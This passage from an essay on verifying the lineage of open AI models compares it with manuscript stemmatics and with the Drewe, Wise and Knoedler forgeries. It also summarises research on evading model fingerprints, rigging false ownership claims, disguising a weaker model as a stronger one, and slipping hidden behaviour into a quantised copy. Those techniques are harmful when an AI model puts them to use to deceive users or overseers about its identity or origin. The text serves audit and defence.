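Scholars have found similar partial remedies. In 1968, Jacques Froger proposed that an editor who finds two conflicting patterns of agreement should trust the more frequent one. When one pattern occurred 15 times and the other once, he gave the first a probability of 15/16, about 94%. His method identifies the main source but ignores the minor one.

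When a copyist changed from one source to another partway through, editors can also treat each section of the copy as a separate manuscript with its own place in the tree. According to Trovato, such changes affect more than 15% of the manuscript transmission of Dante's *Commedia*. An investigator can do the same for models such as StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which took some of its layers from Mistral-7B, by drawing a separate tree for each part.

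A tree based on weights would leave out any parent added by distillation, such as R1 for the R1-Distill models. A diagram that allows several arrows into one model, each labelled with the method used, would represent such histories better.

### Bédier's objection

In 1928 the French medievalist Joseph Bédier reported that, of 110 family trees he had examined for French manuscripts, 105 divided into exactly two branches at the top. The number of branches determines how freely an editor can choose between readings. If there are three, the editor is supposed to accept whatever reading two of them share, but if there are two, every disagreement is a tie and the editor can choose. Bédier suspected that editors were unconsciously drawing the trees that left them this freedom. He preferred to print one good manuscript with as few corrections as possible.

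Later scholars replied that the loss of manuscripts could produce the same pattern. A work may have been copied directly from the original many times, but most of those lines will have died out. The top of the surviving tree is the last manuscript from which at least two lines survive. When survival is rare, the most likely number of surviving lines from that manuscript is exactly two.

*On the Transmission of Texts* (Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau, 2025) tested this reply by simulation. At each step of the model, every manuscript has a fixed chance of being copied and a fixed chance of being destroyed. Copying stops after 250 simulated years, but losses continue for another 250. The researchers then drew the tree that a scholar with perfect judgement could reconstruct from the surviving manuscripts. With settings that fit medieval French tales of chivalry, about 1% of manuscripts survived,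 and 60% to 64% of the trees had two branches at the top.

So bias isn't needed to explain most of what Bédier noticed. Among 117 real trees, though, 77% had two branches (plausible range 65% to 86%). Camps and colleagues suggest that a more detailed simulation could explain the difference, for example by letting some manuscripts be copied more often than others. Until someone shows this, editors' preferences remain a possible explanation for the rest.

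Bédier's suspicion applies more directly to algorithms, because some, such as neighbour joining, can only draw trees in which every junction splits in two. If ten developers separately fine-tune the same base model, the true tree has one parent with ten branches. Given those ten models, neighbour joining will draw eight unnamed ancestors where there was only one.

Placing every item at the tip of a branch also suits manuscripts better than models. In the real manuscript trees that Camps's team studied, only about 2% of the links joined two surviving manuscripts, because the sources of most copies are lost. The parent of an open model, however, is often still available to download.

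TRACE-Edge and MoTHer allow any number of branches, but they must give every model except the root exactly one parent from the models supplied, even if the true parent is missing or the scores are random numbers. They therefore always produce a tree, as would the young philologist Chiesa describes, who is sure that a tree must have existed and thinks, "my task is to recreate it at any cost".

The finished tree does not show how weak the evidence for it was. When Ogawa and colleagues had no training examples, TRACE-Edge returned a complete tree each time for the models based on Llama 3.1-8B, but it found the right parent for only 23% of them. Guessing that every model came directly from the base would have been right for 33%. A safer program would report how much better each chosen parent scored than the next candidate, and would leave a model unattached when the difference was small.

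## Records and marks supplied by the developer

The tests described so far are meant to recover information the developer already has. A developer who wants others to know how it made a model can publish records or embed a mark in the weights. Different kinds of record prove quite different things.

### Model cards and parent tags

A model card is the description a publisher posts with a model. On Hugging Face, the publisher can also name the parent model in a tag called `base_model`. Both show only what the publisher chose to state. Ogawa and colleagues point out that the stated parent can be wrong without dishonesty, for example when someone has re-uploaded another person's model.

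Most publishers leave the tag blank. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found it filled in on 29.6% of 1,922,385 models. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TensorDex*, found usable information about the parent for 25.8% of the 2,751,212 models on the site in March 2026. Even among the most downloaded fifth, 54.3% had no such information. Nearly all the blanks must be omissions, because only a model trained from scratch has no parent, and by Lan and colleagues' count 99.6% of the site's models in 2025 were fine-tuned versions of others.

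Some publishers who omit the tag may still name the parent elsewhere. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) found that reading a model's card traced its parent nearly as well as the best method that learned from a database of links among the site's models and datasets. The cards of untagged models are probably less helpful, since publishers who fill in the tag are likely to write fuller cards. The configuration file that software uses to load a model can also contain the parent's name. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) shows a chatbot's file that still lists Microsoft's DialoGPT-small. However, anyone can edit this file, because it is plain text.

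There are conflicting estimates of how many models have a card. In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) put the share without one at over 50% in one place and over 60% in another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found cards for 67.04% of models. That figure seems more reliable because it comes with an analysis of 1,247,149 cards.

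None of these studies measured how often a stated parent is wrong. Lan and colleagues say that users frequently copy metadata from other repositories or edit it so that it no longer shows the true lineage, but give no rate.

A wrong base model in an adapter's records can damage a model merged from it. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) describes merging several low-rank adapters into Llama 3.1, including one listed for that model but trained by its developer on Llama 3. The merged model scored 21.7 percentage points below the original on a mathematics test, but only 9.2 points below when the researchers left out the faulty adapters. The adapter with the wrong base caused almost all of the difference. Only 6 of 80 randomly sampled adapters passed the researchers' checks, but the other 74 did not necessarily have false labels, because an adapter also failed if its publisher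 had made it for a different version from the one under test or if it barely changed the weights.

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) surveyed developers who publish models on Hugging Face and developers who use them. Undocumented base models were an obstacle to tracing lineage for 40.0% of the publishers and 45.3% of the users. Yet both groups verified base models by relying on metadata and reputation rather than inspecting the models themselves.

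### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short number calculated from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit number, and changing a single weight changes that number completely. Two different files would have the same hash by chance about once in $10^{77}$ comparisons, so matching hashes prove that two files are identical, but not who made them or how. Different hashes prove very little about lineage, because saving the same weights in another format also changes the hash.

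The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, publishes a standard for signing models. Under this standard, the developer lists every file with its hash and then signs the list with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has altered the files or the list since. The signature proves that the holder of the key vouched for exactly these files, but not that the holder made them, because someone who copies a rival's model can sign it just as validly.

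The standard also accepts keys with no verified identity behind them. Signatures from such a key show only that the same unknown person signed the releases. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, a paper from the signing service Sigstore, instead recommends that the training software obtain a certificate tied to the login identity of the developer or the training job and valid just long enough to sign one model.

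NVIDIA signs every model it hosts in its catalogue. Google (2025) recommends checking signatures at every step, including before a model is used in another training run, and acknowledges that the guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the training computers. A company that downloads a signed model to run it still has to check the signature manually, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026).

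### Bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a model's components, such as its parent model and training datasets. It proves that someone declared those components, but not that the list is correct or complete.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automatic tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. Every bill had the model's name and version, but only 39% listed any datasets, and only 211 had a real description rather than placeholder text. The tool builds each bill from what the publisher has posted, so it cannot supply anything the publisher left out.

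A full list of a model's ancestors could be very long. In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) traced the ancestry of 15 model families by hand, including models that had generated, filtered or graded training data as well as those that had supplied weights. They recorded 2,778 dependencies, some nine steps back. Their map of Ai2's Olmo 3 has 681 items and 1,357 links. Ai2 publishes far more than most developers do, so another model's map may be shorter only because its developer disclosed less.

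Some of these links would be very hard to discover without the developer's help. Hong and colleagues found one in Anthropic's own report on Claude 4. The company had accidentally trained an early version of the model on false outputs from Claude 3, which the model then repeated.

### Training transcripts

A training transcript consists of the logs and checkpoints that a developer saves while training a model. Upstage showed such records to an audience to answer the accusation about Solar Open. These records are stronger evidence if an outsider can repeat some of the training.

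This is the idea behind proof of learning, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed in 2021. The developer keeps a series of checkpoints $W_0, W_1, \dots, W_n$, together with the data and settings used between them. A verifier loads checkpoint $W_i$, repeats the training up to the next one, and checks that

$$\lVert W'_{i+1} - W_{i+1} \rVert \le \varepsilon,$$

where $W'_{i+1}$ is the verifier's result and $\varepsilon$ allows for small rounding differences between processors. The verifier also checks that $W_0$ looks like fresh random numbers, since a transcript that starts from someone else's trained weights would otherwise pass. A transcript that passes shows that the stated process could have produced the final weights. It does not quite prove that it did, because someone might construct a false transcript afterwards that fits within the tolerance.

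A verifier should first repeat the intervals in which the weights changed most. Ai2's small OLMo 2 model has 267 published checkpoints, and so 266 intervals. Suppose a dishonest developer with a similar transcript had trained its own model for a while, swapped in a rival's weights, and continued training. Only one interval would be false, and a verifier who repeated 20 at random would have a 7.5% chance of finding it. Starting with the largest changes would find it sooner, because the swap would change the weights far more than ordinary training does.

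Repeating an average interval would take about 1/266 of the computation used in the original training, which is feasible. The verifier also needs the training data, which is a greater obstacle. A company that keeps its data secret could let an auditor do the work on its premises, but everyone else would then have to trust the auditor.

### A chain from base model to quantised release

The model Monarch-7B illustrates how these records would fit together. Its developer merged three models descended from Mistral-7B and published their shares as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. For simplicity, assume that all three were fine-tuned directly from Mistral-7B, and that someone later released a copy of Monarch rounded to 4 bits per weight. Ideally, the developer responsible for each step would sign a statement containing the hashes of the new model and its parents.

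| Model | Signed statement |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | A: trained from random weights |
| Three fine-tuned models | B1, B2 and B3: each fine-tuned from A |
| Monarch-7B | C: merged from B1, B2 and B3 in the stated shares |
| Quantised release | D: C rounded to 4 bits |

A user who downloads D can calculate its hash, find the statement about D, read C's hash there, and continue in the same way back to A.

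Now suppose nobody signed a statement about the merge. Every remaining signature is valid, and the user can still trace D to C and the fine-tuned models to A, but no signed record connects C with the fine-tuned models. If Mistral found a dangerous flaw in A and searched the records for affected models, it would find B1, B2 and B3 but miss C and D. Such gaps are likely, since Cisco reports that organisations often don't keep a clear record of what they changed after downloading a model.

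A gap in the records is easier to fill when the missing step is merging or rounding. These steps give the same result every time if the settings, including any random seed, are the same, so anyone with the parent models and the full recipe can repeat them and compare hashes. Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat exactly, so an investigator would usually have to compare the weights instead.

Comparing weights can also reveal how a model was merged. Bin Adil and Aamir used small samples of the weights to estimate the shares of the three models merged into Monarch as 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, all within 0.011 of the published figures. The method only works with the right candidate ancestors. When they tested AlphaMonarch-7B, a later model made from Monarch, against older ancestors only, they got a share of 0.44 for one grandparent, which does not correspond to anything the developer did.

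A missing signature on D, the quantised release, would be more serious than it looks. Rounding changes almost every byte of the file, so C's signature cannot be used to check D. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a "verifiability gap". A comparison of weights would show that D came from C, but Bin Adil and Aamir warn that rounding to 4 bits or fewer changes the weights about as much as light fine-tuning does. Whoever made the quantised copy could also have trained it a little, perhaps to add a hidden behaviour, and the comparison might not reveal it. Repeating the rounding on C would reveal the extra training, provided the publisher had named the software and settings.

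### John Drewe and the London archives

In the 1980s and 1990s, the British con man John Drewe sold modern paintings that his accomplice John Myatt had forged. Drewe posed as a researcher to gain access to archives in London, including the Tate Gallery's, and planted documents there that gave the paintings a false history. Buyers who looked beyond the seller's own papers could then find that history in a respected archive. A London court sent Drewe to prison in 1999.

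Drewe exploited two weaknesses in the records. Nothing tied a document to a particular painting, so a catalogue entry giving a title, size and date would fit any picture a forger painted to match. Drewe, who was the seller, could also add to records that other people were supposed to keep, and nothing showed when he had done so.

A signed record that includes a model's hash applies to that file and no other. But the hash doesn't restrict who keeps the record, so a seller can invent a history today, add the hash and a date two years in the past, and sign the result.

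To prevent this, someone other than the seller has to keep the record and show when they received it. Sigstore uses a transparency log, a public list where people can add entries but nobody can quietly change or remove them. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes how users check signatures against this log, and *Sentry* (2025) explains that any party can do so. If the London archives had worked this way, a letter dated 1955 would have had an entry date decades later.

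Such a log can also help date weights, which carry no date of their own. An entry proves that a model existed by a certain day, though the developer may have made it much earlier. A company that logs its model's hash before a rival releases a similar model can later show that it did not copy the release.

The log's operator does not check whether statements are true, however, so a developer can log false ones. Having the training system produce the record can reduce reliance on the developer's word. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, which creates and signs a bill of materials during training, and AICert, which ties the training settings and dataset hashes to a proof from the computer's hardware. Users then have to trust the hardware and its operator, who may still be the seller.

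### Marks planted in the model

Anyone can delete a model card or republish weights without their signature, but an embedded mark is harder to remove because it is part of the model.

The simplest kind of mark is a trigger, a secret phrase to which the developer trains the model to give a planted answer. To test a suspected copy, the developer sends it the phrase, which requires only black-box access. But *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (Hwang, Nasery and colleagues, 2026) notes that such odd questions and answers can attract attention, and that ordinary changes to how a company runs the model may prevent an exact match.

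Researchers have also studied a statistical method based on the "green list" of favoured tokens that developers can use to detect distillation. The developer trains a preference for these tokens into the model's weights, but only for one kind of text, such as French. To test a suspect model, the developer asks it questions in French and checks whether green tokens are unusually common in its answers.

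The mark can seriously reduce the quality of the model's output. When Hwang and colleagues had a model write stories in French with a strong version of the mark, its average score from an AI judge fell from 7.76 to 3.73. An earlier study had judged the strong version nearly harmless, and when they repeated that study, accuracy on a set of French test questions fell only from 64% to 61%. Their gentler version favours a green token only if it is already almost as likely as the model's most likely token. Each answer then contains less evidence, but the developer can combine many answers. In their tests, the gentler version gave better writing for the same chance of detection.

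These marks identify a single owner. *LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) presents a mark that each developer in a chain can add without erasing the earlier ones. A secret key selects groups of weights and assigns each weight $w_i$ a sign $s_i$, either $+1$ or $-1$. Each group stores one bit, which is 1 if the sum $\sum_i s_i w_i$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose a group contains the weights 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, with the secret signs +, −, − and +. Multiplying each weight by its sign and adding the results gives 0.3. To store a 1 more securely, the developer moves every weight by 0.05 in the direction of its sign, to 0.35, −0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, which raises the sum to 0.5. Later fine-tuning should be unrelated to the secret signs, so in a large group its effects on the sum should mostly cancel out. Another developer's mark uses different signs, so it should also interfere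 little.

The researchers put four marks into small language models, fine-tuning the models three times along the way, and recovered every bit of all four marks. After they rounded one model's weights to 4 bits, they could read over 90% of each mark. The largest model had only 1.3 billion weights, and the researchers did not test merging, so it is unclear whether the marks would survive a history like Monarch's. Reading a mark also requires the weights. The marks show which developers contributed to a model, but not in what order.

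A LineageMark claim succeeds if at least 24 of the mark's 32 bits match. A wrong key would do this by chance about 0.35% of the time, which fits the one false acceptance in 200 trials. But someone who tried 1,000 keys would have a 97% chance of finding one that worked. An impostor could also pick any key, read off whatever 32 bits it produced, and claim to have planted them.

A developer can guard against such claims by recording a hash of the mark's key and message in a public log before releasing the model. The mark then ties the weights to that record even after someone alters the file and so changes the file's hash, and the log shows that the developer did not invent the claim later.

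Marks could also help to trace leaks. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mistral's chief executive confirmed the source of Miqu, a Mistral model that appeared online in January 2024. It came from an employee of a business customer with early access. A signature from Mistral would have been the same on every customer's copy, but a different mark in each copy could have identified the customer, unless someone had removed the mark first.

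## Forged and hidden lineage, and how a verdict is graded

Most tests of lineage work best when nobody is trying to defeat them, but people may try in three ways. A developer may hide a model's real parent or claim a false one, and an accuser may invent a link between its own model and an innocent rival's. Protecting against one fraud can make another easier. A test that reacts to faint resemblances will expose more hidden parents, but it will also help an accuser falsely claim descent.

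### Hiding a real parent

Cisco lists rewritten metadata, a substituted tokenizer and a chain of modifications as ways to conceal a model's parent. Evidence of lineage can also disappear unintentionally. In *From Bits to Beliefs*, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared their own embedded mark, SimPrint, with five earlier ones. When they merged marked models in equal parts with other fine-tuned models, SimPrint survived, but two of the earlier marks became undetectable in all three models they used. A missing mark therefore shows neither that a model is unrelated nor that someone deliberately removed the mark.

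Deliberate evasion is harder to resist. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, tested ten published black-box schemes against an opponent who runs a copied model as a service. The opponent knows how the scheme works but not its secret questions, and wants the service to stay useful to customers. For eight of the schemes, all of the owner's questions failed to identify the model. For another, 94% failed. For the last, a statistical watermark, 65% failed, so an owner with enough questions might still detect the watermark.

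A negative black-box result is therefore weak evidence of independence if the operator had a reason to cheat. The experiments did not test comparisons of weights, so being able to demand the weights helps whoever judges a dispute.

### Claiming a false identity

A company that sells access to a model may also want people to mistake it for a different model. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, studied a provider that advertises a strong model but secretly runs a cheaper one. They altered weak models so that they consistently passed as stronger ones in representative black-box tests and still answered ordinary questions acceptably. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a small alteration cannot make a weak model imitate a strong one perfectly, but customers may not be able to afford enough questions to detect the difference.

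That fraud concerns which model is running, not which model it came from, but a developer who wanted to claim a famous parent could exploit the same weakness. The possibility of fraud also limits how strong behavioural evidence can be. Suppose an unrelated model would match a fingerprint by coincidence one time in a billion, but 1% of operators of unrelated models would fake the match. The denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a match if the models are unrelated, is then about 0.01, so the ratio cannot exceed about 100, however unlikely a coincidence is.

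### Accusing an innocent developer

In a false-claim attack, the accuser designs a test that will link an innocent developer's model to its own. The easiest way is to choose the test after seeing the model. With SimPrint, for example, an owner asks 192 questions that each have two possible answers, and a secret key determines which answer counts as 0 and which as 1. The 192 digits encode an eight-letter word, with enough redundancy to recover it despite many wrong answers. If an unrelated model's answers were random, they would produce the right word about twice in $10^{33}$ tries. That probability applies only if the key was fixed before the answers were collected, because an accuser who writes the key afterward can make any model's answers produce any word.

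The defence, as with LineageMark, is to fix the test before releasing the model. The owner time-stamps a hash of the word, the key and a random number. In a dispute, the judge checks that the hash matches these values and predates the disputed model's deployment. Until then, the hash reveals nothing about the questions, so a thief cannot use it to find the mark.

Comparisons of weights need similar discipline if the accuser can choose any part of the test. HuRef's calculation uses a set of tokens as well as the weights. *SELF* (2025) reports that an accuser who controls the tokens can make Qwen1.5-7B seem closely related to Llama 2 7B without changing either model. A judge can prevent this by choosing the tokens.

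#### Why a time stamp is not enough

An accuser can also rig a test before the victim's model exists. Models trained for the same task tend to make some of the same mistakes, so questions designed to provoke those mistakes will make nearly any such model look copied, including models not yet trained. Accepting that result would be like an editor treating two manuscripts as related because they share a slip that any copyist might make. *FIT-Print* (2025), which proposes a fingerprint meant to resist such false claims, warns that they threaten every model registered after the accuser's.

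Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, tested false ownership claims on image classifiers. When they used one scheme honestly, independent models gave the incriminating answer at most 10% of the time, and real copies gave it at least 48% of the time. With rigged questions, an innocent model gave it 94% of the time, even though its design and training data differed from those of the accuser's model. The same approach worked against Amazon's commercial face-analysis service. At a moderately strict threshold, an accuser whose model was 75% accurate could successfully claim ownership of a model that was 86% accurate.

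Liu and colleagues did not test language models, but these also share many mistakes, so it would be unwise to assume they are safe.

A judge can try the accuser's questions on models known to be independent and reject the claim if those models also look stolen. The judge needs to test several, because even if none of ten looks stolen, the questions could still falsely flag up to about 26% of independent models. An accuser allowed to submit many claims can also learn which questions pass this check, so Liu and colleagues recommend limiting the number of claims or making them costly.

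It would be safer for the judge to write the questions. For a fingerprint, the judge can do this once there is a dispute, and the accuser has to time-stamp only its model. But an embedded mark would require the judge to supply questions before each release, even though few models ever end up in a dispute.

Developers could instead train their models to resist rigged questions. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, this reduced the share of incriminating answers from 94% to 33%, but also lowered the model's accuracy from 86% to 83%. Such training can take 3 to 30 times as long as usual, and the innocent party would have to pay for it.

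### T. J. Wise's first editions

A false accuser can also invent an "original" with an early date, as Thomas J. Wise did with Victorian pamphlets. Wise was one of Britain's most respected book collectors and bibliographers. With another collector, Harry Buxton Forman, he printed works by famous authors as pamphlets and dated them earlier than the real first editions. Collectors paid high prices for the pamphlets, believing they were rare private printings.

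The most valuable was a pamphlet of Elizabeth Barrett Browning's *Sonnets from the Portuguese* marked "Reading, 1847", three years before the poems' first known publication. In 1934 the book dealers John Carter and Graham Pollard proved this date was impossible. According to the University of Delaware Library's *Creative Forgeries*, the paper contained chemical wood, which papermakers first used in 1874, and the typeface dated from between 1880 and 1883. They also identified the printer, Richard Clay and Son, by recognising the typeface in a facsimile the firm had openly printed for Wise.

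The Spectator's *A True Detective Story*, a review of Carter and Pollard's book, gives other reasons for doubt. Nobody could find a copy with an inscription or binding from the 1840s, and a friend who had supposedly arranged the printing never mentioned it in her letters to the poet. The story of how the pamphlet came about first appeared in print in 1894, on the word of an anonymous informant. These gaps justified an investigation. A small private edition might have left few traces, but that would not explain the paper and type.

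Wise usually avoided imitating real books, because anyone with a genuine copy could compare the two. When he and Forman imitated a pamphlet by the poet Algernon Charles Swinburne, a bibliographer noticed by 1894 that the paper was different. The invented editions had no genuine copies and went largely unquestioned for decades. A developer gets the same protection by naming an unreleased in-house model as the parent, since outsiders have no copy of the parent to compare.

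### The Knoedler paintings

The New York gallery Knoedler sold forgeries as works by Mark Rothko, Jackson Pollock and other modern painters. The Art Newspaper (2016) reports that a Long Island dealer, Glafira Rosales, had brought the gallery about 40 undocumented paintings at below-market prices. The gallery paid $950,000 for a supposed Rothko and sold it for $8.4 million. The law firm Carter Ledyard & Milburn (2020) notes that the unnamed collector who supposedly owned the paintings did not exist.

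In 2003 the International Foundation for Art Research (IFAR) found the ownership account of one "Pollock" "inconceivable", according to The Art Newspaper. Knoedler then named someone else as the person who had supposedly helped the collector buy the paintings, as the National Law Review's *Object Lessons* describes. A revised story does not prove fraud, because honest sellers also correct mistakes, but this revision kept the sale possible without adding any documents.

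Judgements of style conflicted. The painter Richard Diebenkorn's daughter had told the gallery in 1994 that works under her father's name didn't "look right". In 2012 the art historian Stephen Polcari still said that the quality of the paintings had convinced him. Skilled forgers work hard on the qualities that experts admire, so Polcari's admiration was weak evidence. The pigments were much stronger evidence because, according to Goldman, tests on one "Pollock" found two pigments that did not exist until after Pollock died in 1956.

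Laboratory evidence is useful only if people get to see it. Gilbert (2016), in *Knoedler asked forensic conservator to revise 'negative' report*, reports the conservator James Martin's testimony that Knoedler had asked him to remove key findings from a report on two other paintings, including a pigment not yet in use at their supposed date. A company that pays for a test of its own model could also ask the examiner to remove findings, so the examiner needs a right to publish that the company cannot revoke.

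### Anachronisms in a model

Paper and pigments can expose a forgery because other records show when people first made them. Weights have no date, but they can contain information that can be dated.

The most obvious sign of a false date is knowledge of later events. A model that its developer dates to 2024 should not know the exact score of a match played in 2026. An examiner should run the model without internet access and ask about many results that nobody could have predicted. Enough correct answers would show that someone trained it after the claimed date. But ignorance of recent events does not show that a model is old, since a developer can train a new one on old text, just as a forger can use old paper.

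A tokenizer can also be too recent for a model's claimed origin. Developers build a tokenizer's list of tokens from text, so a tokenizer with a separate entry for "COVID" almost certainly dates from after February 2020, when the World Health Organization named the disease. A tokenizer might also match, entry for entry, one that another company first built in 2025. However, someone may have replaced the model's original tokenizer, in which case this evidence dates only the replacement.

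The most convincing anachronism would be weights from a third party's later model. Suppose an accuser presents an "original" dated 2024, and a reliable test shows that it shares weights with a model an uninvolved company first trained in 2025. If that company's dated checkpoints show its model developing from random weights, the accuser's date must be false.

Anachronisms reveal only the latest change to a model. A printed page keeps its original paper, but a developer can continue training the same model for years. If a model said to date from 2024 knows about later events, that proves the file is not from 2024, but the company may have had an earlier version then. Anachronisms are therefore most useful against an accuser who presents a file as an untouched original.

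Anachronisms are less useful for finding a hidden parent, because a developer who conceals a parent may be honest about dates. An examiner can look instead for something the developer could not have obtained independently, such as Llama3-V's ability to read the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips.

### What counts as proof

Cisco's definition of model provenance accepts three sources of evidence:

- official documentation in which the developer names the parent and the method;
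- verification of the checkpoints by matching hashes, comparing layers or repeating the derivation;
- authoritative analysis by a third party, either peer-reviewed or widely cited.

Official documentation is better evidence when the developer names a parent model than when it denies having one. Naming a parent usually gives credit to someone else and may bring licence obligations, whereas calling a model original does neither. A claim to a prestigious parent still needs checking, because it may help sell the model.

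Wide citation is a poor test of an analysis. Wise listed his own forgeries in his bibliographies, which were standard works, and other scholars relied on those entries. Knoedler gave the buyers of its "Rothko" a list of 11 experts who had viewed the painting, but several of them testified that they had never authenticated it, according to The Art Newspaper. A calculation that a few people have repeated from the weights is better supported than one that many people have only cited.

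If the evidence is ambiguous, Cisco labels the two models "independent". It reasons that a false link can immediately lead to a licensing accusation or a security alert, while manual reviews and audits should catch a link that the first check missed. The choice depends on the cost of each error. If $p$ is the probability of descent, $C_F$ the cost of a false link and $C_M$ the cost of a missed one, declaring a link has the lower expected cost when

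$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}.$$

If a false link is nine times as bad as a missed one, $p$ must exceed 90%. That threshold is sensible for a public accusation, but someone deciding whether to check a model for a backdoor might reasonably act on a much lower probability.

A worse problem is that the label "independent" could mean either that a sensitive test found no relationship or that nobody had enough evidence to decide. A later reader cannot tell which, and may mistake a lack of evidence for a finding of independence.

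### A graded verdict

Carter and Pollard judged the pamphlets they investigated to be either "demonstrably forgeries" or "open to grave suspicion", in the words of the scholar A. S. G. Edwards. Tests of paper and type proved that more than half of some fifty pamphlets were forgeries, and the combined evidence left little doubt about the rest. The University of Delaware Library still calls the authenticity of another suspect pamphlet, by Lord Byron, "inconclusive". Its paper has an 1833 watermark, but this does not contradict the title page, which gives only the date of the poem, 1806.

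Auction houses use a longer scale. A painter's name alone means the house believes the painter made the work. "Attributed to" means probably by the painter, "studio of" means from the painter's workshop, "circle of", "follower of" and "manner of" indicate looser connections, and "after" means a copy. The scale mixes the house's confidence with the work's relationship to the painter. "Attributed to" expresses doubt about who painted the work, but a house can be certain that a work is "after" a painter.

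A verdict on a model should give the relationship, such as "fine-tuned from model A", separately from the confidence, such as "probable". Five grades of confidence would cover most cases.

| Grade | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Established | No realistic alternative remains, and the evidence does not depend only on the accuser's word |
| Probable | The claimed relationship explains the evidence much better than any alternative, but an alternative remains possible |
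| Unresolved | The evidence is missing or fits several explanations |
| Improbable | A sensitive test found no trace of the relationship, or reliable records point elsewhere |
| Excluded | Outsiders have checked time-stamped records of the whole training process, which leave no room for the relationship |

The grades have no percentages because the probability of descent depends partly on how likely descent seemed before anyone examined the evidence, and the two sides will rarely agree on that. Even a verdict of "excluded" requires care, because Liu and colleagues cite research showing that someone can fake a valid-looking training record for less than the original training cost. The developer should therefore time-stamp its records as training proceeds.

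Llama3-V shows why each claim needs its own grade.

| Claim | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-V used MiniCPM's tokenizer | Established | The Stanford team admitted it |
| Llama3-V learned from MiniCPM, or began as a copy of it | Established | It shared a skill based on unpublished scans, and the team apologised for failing to credit the Chinese researchers |
| The team copied MiniCPM's weights | Probable | The similarity to a slightly altered MiniCPM fits copying better than distillation, but that report is second-hand |

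Nasery and colleagues state without qualification that Llama3-V is a derivative of MiniCPM. Under Cisco's definition, that is correct whether the Llama3-V team copied MiniCPM's weights or distilled the model. The narrower claim that the team copied the weights still needs a direct comparison, which would be possible if anyone has kept the withdrawn files. The first accusation against Upstage should have been graded only "unresolved", even before the company showed its training logs.

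### Who should judge

Wise's forgeries lasted partly because he controlled so much of the evidence. The Spectator (1937) observed that the pamphlets depended entirely on Wise for their discovery, bibliographical standing, ownership history and sale. An AI company can have similar control over an accusation if it owns the supposed parent model, designs the test, runs it and announces the result. Anthropic is in a similar position when it accuses competitors based on its own account logs.

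Independent experts have reasons to keep quiet. Carter and Pollard did not name Wise as the forger because they lacked conclusive proof and could have faced a libel suit. Christopher Rothko, the painter's son, testified that he told Knoedler's director the supposed Rothko was "beautiful" but said no more "because I didn't want to be sitting here today". Praise can also lead to a lawsuit. Courthouse News reports that a judge allowed a buyer's claims to proceed against a Rothko scholar who had vouched for another of Knoedler's paintings.

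Silence of this kind biases the public record. If experts praise a painting but keep their doubts private, a buyer who counts opinions will overestimate its support. The same could happen with models if researchers privately fail to confirm a company's claim of originality but publish nothing because they fear legal action.

*iSeal* (2025) divides the work among the owner, a registration authority that records the original model, and a judge who decides whether a suspect is a copy. This is better than letting the accuser do all three jobs. But iSeal gives the judge only black-box access, the setting in which Nasery and colleagues found evasion so effective. A court or regulator that could order both sides to hand over their weights and training records would be in a stronger position. It would still need technical experts, many of whom work for AI companies or sell tools for tracing models.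 These experts should disclose those interests and publish their calculations, and the judge should fix the tests and thresholds before anyone sees the results.

Careful wording may also make it easier for experts to speak. IFAR reported that it could not conclude that the painting was authentic, which described the evidence without accusing Knoedler of selling a forgery. Similarly, an examiner can call a model's descent "probable" or "unresolved" without calling the model stolen, though this does not guarantee protection from a lawsuit.

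The judge also has to decide who pays. Making claims costly would discourage false accusers, as Liu and colleagues intend, but it could also keep out a small developer with a genuine complaint against a large company. The judge could take a deposit and return it unless the accuser has rigged the test or withheld evidence, which would deter fraud without punishing honest mistakes.

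## What lineage settles under a licence

Proof that one model descends from another shows how it was made, but does not by itself establish infringement. The original developer must also have a right that a court would enforce against the person accused of infringement. The licence must cover the kind of derivation involved, such as fine-tuning, merging or distillation, and the accused must have broken one of its conditions, for example by leaving out a required notice.

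The art world similarly distinguishes authenticity from title, the legal right to own a work. Nobody doubted that Gustav Klimt painted the *Portrait of Adele Bloch-Bauer I*, which hung for decades in a Vienna museum. The dispute was over who owned it, which tests on the paint could not have settled. The Nazis had taken it from its owner, and in 2006 Austria returned it to the owner's heirs.

How someone obtained data can matter as much as how they obtained a painting. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bartz v. Anthropic. A US federal court held that training a model on books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. A pirated copy can contain the same words as a lawful one, so the text alone would not have shown which copies were pirated.

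The comparison with title to a painting is limited, because a developer whose weights are copied still has them, while the owner of a stolen painting has lost it. Disputes about models are therefore mostly about whether someone had permission to copy or use the weights, rather than who should possess them.

### Whether anyone has a right in the weights

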